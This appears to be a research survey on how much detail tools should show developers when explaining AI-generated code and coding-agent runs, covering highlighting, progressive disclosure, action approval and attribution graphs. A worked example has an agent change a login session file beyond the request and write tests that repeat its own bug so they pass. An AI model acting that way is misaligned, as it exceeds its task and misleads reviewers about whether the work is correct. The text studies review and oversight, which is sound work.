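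A line display needs a rule for combining token scores, and if it averages them, it could fail because of the averaging rather than because it marks whole lines. Researchers could test the display twice, once with the average score and once with the lowest. The amount of highlighting is also hard to hold constant, since three marked lines cover far more code than three marked tokens. Researchers could match the number of marks in one part of the experiment and the area covered in another.

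The scores would also have to be related to the bugs. Otherwise they wouldn't help developers in any unit, and the experiment would find no difference between units even if the choice matters when scores are useful. Researchers could plant the bugs and set how often a low score falls on one. That would isolate the effect of the display, but they would still need a second experiment with real scores, because Gros and Devanbu found that their probes predicted errors better for lines than for tokens.

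The main results should be how many bugs people catch, how many correct programs they reject and how long they take. Some programs must be correct, or people could score well by rejecting every program. Comparing people's ratings with a separate measure of load, such as the button-press task that White and colleagues used, could show whether a display that feels easier also takes less effort.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than any of these surveys, but not impossibly large. By a standard calculation, it would need about 390 independent decisions with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 50% to 60%. Forty programmers making ten decisions per display would provide 400. Decisions by the same person, or about the same program, aren't fully independent, so the exact number needed would depend on how much decisions vary by person and program.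 The expertise reversal effect is a good reason to compare beginners with experienced programmers, though that would require even more participants.

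## Choosing the level of detail for a developer's task

The right level of detail depends on what the developer has to decide. A programmer who wants to know whether a coding agent has changed too much needs different information from one who suspects a wrong constant. (A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands until it considers a task finished.) The experiments on highlights and charts suggest a way to choose, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

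1. Name the decision the developer faces, such as whether to accept a change or ask for a different approach.
2. Find the smallest unit that could change that decision, including the context needed to judge it.
3. Limit the marks to the number that the developer will actually check.
4. Offer finer detail on request.

The unit in the second step can be larger than the error. In the sleep example, the error is a single token, `60`, but it looks wrong only next to the line that passes `delay` to a function that counts in seconds. The smallest useful unit is therefore both lines.

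For the third step, the limit should depend on how programmers respond to the marks, which a tool could measure by recording how often they open or edit marked code. A limit based only on time saved would be generous. If missing a bug wastes an hour and checking a mark takes two minutes, a mark is worth checking even when it has only a 1-in-30 chance of pointing to a bug. But at that rate, a programmer would spend an hour on checks for every bug found, and many would start to ignore the marks, as one participant in the highlighting experiment did.

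### A change to five files

Suppose that a programmer asks an agent to let users choose how many hours an app waits before it retries a failed upload. The agent changes 79 lines in five files:

| File | What the agent did | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| `settings.py` | Added a setting for the number of hours | 14 |
| `retry.py` | Added a function that waits | 22 |
| `upload.py` | Called that function after a failed upload | 9 |
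| `session.py` | Kept users logged in for 24 hours instead of one | 3 |
| `test_retry.py` | Added tests | 31 |

The new function contains the bug from the sleep example, `delay = hours * 60`. The agent made the same mistake in its tests, which check that one hour gives a delay of 60, so they all pass.

| What the programmer looks at | What they can notice | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The whole change, summarised by file | The longer login session wasn't part of the request | To have the agent undo it |
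| The function in `upload.py` | It waits for hours before it replies to the user's browser | To ask for a retry in the background |
| The two lines that set and use the delay | The code needs seconds, but the calculation gives minutes | To reject the calculation |
| The token `60` | Which value to replace | To change it to 3600 |

No single level of detail is enough for this task. Every token in an edit to `session.py` could be highly probable even if nobody asked for the edit. The summary that `retry.py` "waits for the chosen number of hours" sounds fine but is false. Token-level detail is useful mainly for correcting an error once the programmer knows what is wrong.

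Starting with the summary can save time, but only if programmers reject enough changes at that stage. Suppose that reading the summary takes two minutes and checking every line takes 20. If a programmer rejects 30% of changes after reading the summary, the average review takes 16 minutes. If they reject fewer than 10%, skipping the summary would be quicker, unless it also helps them read the code faster.

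Developers seem to catch many problems at the coarser levels. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than requested (51%). Scores for single tokens would reveal little about any of these. But the survey covers only problems that developers noticed, so it can't show how many wrong constants they missed.

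### Detail on request

The fourth step is a form of progressive disclosure. In *Progressive Disclosure*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen traces the classic evidence for it to 1984, when John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM blocked a word processor's advanced functions for new users. The restricted version helped beginners make fewer errors at first and learn the program more effectively.

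Carroll and Carrithers hid functions that beginners didn't need yet. Hiding part of an explanation is riskier because a programmer who doesn't know about a bug has no particular reason to ask for more detail.

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) tested something closer to token-level explanations, using a program built to judge how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a meter for the whole text. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the meter as the person typed. Both versions used the same model, which added up weights for individual words.

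The researchers first showed 74 people animations of the two versions with Latin filler text. People expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average, compared with 4.24 for the plain meter. The participants then used both versions to write about an emotional experience. Afterwards, their preferences were split evenly between the coloured words and the meter alone.

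Thirteen people called the colours distracting, but NASA-TLX scores were almost identical for the two versions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people overestimate the benefits of detail than that detail overloads them. Springer and Whittaker suggest that a more sensitive measure of load might have shown a difference. Colours that change while someone is writing are also probably more distracting than colours on finished code.

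About a quarter of the people who chose the plain meter did so because they thought it took the context of their writing into account, which neither version did. The version with coloured words exposed the program's mistakes. One participant considered "isolated" the most negative word in their text, saw that the program had marked it as unimportant and "couldn't get past that".

Springer and Whittaker conclude that users may benefit from simple feedback that initially hides possible errors. This may be reasonable for a mood meter, where a mistake does little harm, but it would be a poor principle for reviewing code, where the purpose is to find errors.

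In a second study, they interviewed 12 students, half of whom saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". Four of the 12 thought the colours contradicted the meter. One saw more green words than red and couldn't understand why the overall rating was negative. The student had assumed every word counted equally, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. A programmer who opens a line score to see its token scores could be confused in the same way, so the tool should show how it combined them.

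The researchers then proposed a design with more steps. The first click would reveal a sentence about how the program works, the second would show the few most important words, and later clicks would add the remaining words and details of the model. They didn't test this design, and the experiment by Anik and Bunt gives some reason to doubt that it would reduce cognitive load.

For code, the short view could at least show warnings from the more detailed level. The summary of `retry.py` could add "one calculation to check", which would give the programmer a reason to open it. To do this, the tool must combine scores in a way that keeps low ones visible instead of averaging them away. It must also detect the doubtful line, which generation probabilities would not do in this case.

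### Tools with several levels

*Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies progressive disclosure to coding agents with CopilotLens, an add-on for the open-source agent Kilo Code. When the agent finishes, a side panel shows a short summary of each changed file, with links to the new code. If the programmer asks for more about a change, an AI model lists the existing code that probably influenced the change, the conventions it follows and other ways to write it.

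In the upload example, the first level could draw attention to `session.py`. The second might give a good clue to the bug by showing that another function in the project also multiplies hours by 60, which is correct there because that function needs minutes.

CopilotLens works out these reasons from the finished code, so it can explain the output of any agent, including one based on a closed model. But the reasons may be plausible without being faithful. This matters a great deal to someone trying to find out why the model made the mistake, but it may not matter to a reviewer, because a link to similar code is useful whether or not the agent relied on it.

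Khati and colleagues suggest turning CodeQ into an extension for the code editor VS Code. A programmer who points at some code would see a short message, while someone debugging the model would see the full heatmaps and tables. In their example, the message contains a warning that the variable name `filter_and_return_odds` heavily influenced the output and a suggestion to add type hints or a clearer description.

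This message is much easier to read than a table of categories, and it includes a recommended action. But it doesn't show whether the code is wrong, and models often should rely on a descriptive name. If the message appeared for every function with a good name, programmers would probably learn to ignore it. Even a short explanation fails the first step of the procedure if it doesn't help with the decision at hand.

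In *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification*, Tang, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked developers about levels of detail after the developers had used a working tool. Fifteen developers, ten of them graduate students, modified unfamiliar code with an add-on that described any selected code in one to three sentences. They could then request a change by editing the description or writing an instruction.

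The developers could already partly control the level of detail by selecting more or less code. One started with a summary of the whole file and gradually narrowed the selection to a 50-line function. Developers complained that some summaries were too general to show them where to make an edit, and that overly detailed ones could mention the same thing several times, so changing one mention left the others out of date.

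Several participants wanted a short summary that they could expand, and one suggested highlighting the matching code when the reader points at a sentence. Tang and colleagues didn't build or test these features. They had chosen short summaries because people in early trials found longer ones harder to use.

Another participant complained that the tool worded the summary differently each time. Nielsen recommends keeping every control in a fixed place and varying only how much is shown, and the same advice seems sensible for explanations. If the wording changes whenever a programmer asks for more detail, they have to work out whether the code has changed too.

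Liutova (2026), in *Explainable AI Code Generation Assistant*, built an add-on that explains code at several levels of detail and links each part of an explanation to lines of code. She tested it with AI models instead of developers. An agent solved 33 of 50 repair tasks when the code included the explanations and 32 when it didn't. The explanations made little difference to the agent's results, but the experiment can't show whether they would help a person review its work.

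| Design | Shown first | Available on request | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Whittaker's proposal | Overall rating | A sentence, then the main words, then further details | No, only interviews about a simpler version |
| CopilotLens | Summary of each file | Likely influences, conventions and alternatives | No |
| CodeQ extension | Short message for programmers | Heatmaps and tables for model debuggers | No, and not yet built |
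| Adjustable code summaries | Short description | Longer description | No, but developers asked for them |
| Liutova's add-on | Explanation at one of several levels | Matching lines of code | No |

### Approving what an agent does

Choosing the level of detail is more urgent with agents because they produce so much code to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

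*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. AI-generated code may be harder to understand, or it may have more faults to discuss.

Some of an agent's work doesn't appear in the code it writes. An agent may read a file containing passwords, install a package or delete data, and still produce a good code change. Scores for the tokens, lines or functions in that change wouldn't show any of this, so the explanation has to cover the agent's actions.

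Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

People who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. Another possible explanation is that cautious people tend both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

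How much detail an approval request needs depends on the harm the action could do. These two commands differ by a single space:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf build/*` | Deletes what is in the `build` folder |
| `rm -rf build/ *` | Deletes the `build` folder and almost everything else in the current folder |

A summary such as "clean up the build folder" could describe the agent's intention in both cases, so the developer needs to see the exact text of a destructive command, with the targets clearly separated. A description of a few words is usually enough for a harmless search of the project.

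Even harmless actions can be worth showing in detail if the developer might want to interrupt the agent. *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped listing the names of the files it read and instead displayed only a line such as "Read 3 files", which users could expand. Developers objected that the names helped them notice early when the agent was working from the wrong files. The head of Claude Code replied that a simpler display lets people focus on code changes and command output.

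Both sides are partly right, because they have different decisions in mind. A developer judging a finished code change mostly doesn't need the names of the files the agent read, but one deciding whether to stop the agent now may need at least that much detail. Showing the names only on request doesn't help much with the second decision, since the developer would have to keep expanding lines while the agent works. Complaints about the removal of file names come mainly from people who dislike it, so they don't show how many users want the names back.

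A fixed default level of detail may suit few developers. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, compared with 2% for differences between activities. The study measured autonomy rather than detail, and most of the variation remained unexplained, but the result is a reason to let developers adjust the level of detail themselves instead of setting it only by the type of task.

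### Reading the record of a long run

An agent's complete record is far too long for a display designed for a completion. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent. Much of this is instructions and tool output rather than new code, but marking just 1% of the tokens would still produce 230 to 12,000 marks.

Hutter and Pradel built AgentStepper to help developers debug coding agents. It writes a one-sentence summary of each message between the agent's program, the language model and the tools. Because agents repeat many of their instructions, the summary focuses on what is new since the previous message. The developer can open the full message, compare it with another, or pause the agent and edit its next step.

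Twelve people tried to understand one run and find bugs in two agents, using either AgentStepper or the raw logs:

| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score for understanding the run | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 17% | 60% |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The AgentStepper study is some of the best evidence for short summaries with detail on request, because participants found more bugs and also felt less frustrated. But they understood the run only slightly better, and with so few participants that difference could easily be due to chance. The summaries may have helped less than the other features, such as comparing messages and pausing the agent. Testing a version of AgentStepper without summaries could have shown whether they did.

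For longer runs, even one sentence per message may be too much detail. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who leaves an agent to investigate a question overnight. By morning, the agent has run 46 experiments, written 166 reports and adopted a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. The researcher doesn't need to read every step but does need to know about that rule, because it affects what the results mean.

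Atlas therefore organises the run by goals and decisions. A tree shows which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, the agent's reasons, and the documents each direction produced. In the upload example, one branch could show that the agent chose to wait inside the upload function instead of scheduling a later retry, and the programmer could reject that choice without reading the code.

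Fourteen researchers reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat and a list of files. Both versions included the complete transcript. Participants reported that they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas and that their workload was substantially lower. These ratings don't show whether people would have spotted a bad scoring rule. A tree also has to leave out most steps, and if it omits an important decision, the reader may never think to look for it.

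*Agent ATO* (2026) instead keeps individual actions visible by turning an agent's log into a timeline, with a small rectangle for each action. Users can filter the timeline by type of action, such as searches or edits. Two case studies demonstrate the method by comparing repeated runs of the same task, but they don't measure how well people use it. Someone looking at such a timeline could notice a pattern, such as an agent repeatedly editing the same file, without reading each action. This much detail may therefore be manageable when the reader only has to look for a pattern.

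### Grouping detail to debug a model

Even people who debug models, who often have hours to study fine detail, group it before they try to interpret it. Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in March 2025, are an example.

An attribution graph traces how a model produced one output. To build one, researchers replace part of the model with a trained substitute whose "features" are easier to interpret than the original neurons. For instance, a feature might respond to mentions of Texas. Each active feature is a node in the graph, and the connections between nodes show how strongly one feature affected another or the output.

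The full graph for even a short prompt is too large to read, so the researchers simplify it in two steps. First, an algorithm removes the nodes that contribute least. This typically cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Then the researchers examine the remaining features and manually group those with similar roles.

In one of their examples, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the simplified graph, features related to Dallas activate a group for Texas. That group and another for capitals then lead to the answer, Austin. A reader can follow this account easily but would struggle to make sense of the individual features. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas group with that of a California group, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the Texas group played the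 role they had given it.

Specialists therefore have trouble with unfiltered detail too, which supports grouping in general but not any particular set of units for code. The researchers looked at features individually and then grouped them by the role they played in one output, whereas CodeQ assigns tokens to fixed categories in advance. The researchers also tested some of their groups by changing the model's internal activity, which is a much stronger check than CodeQ's fall in entropy.

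Anthropic's researchers also said that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A developer may accept this when investigating a recurring failure, but not when checking the upload change before lunch.

Grouping by hand can also lead researchers to see the explanation they expected. In May 2025, Anthropic released open-source tools for making these graphs, along with a website where users can inspect features and create their own groups. Someone who doubts the Texas group can check what its features respond to and divide it differently.
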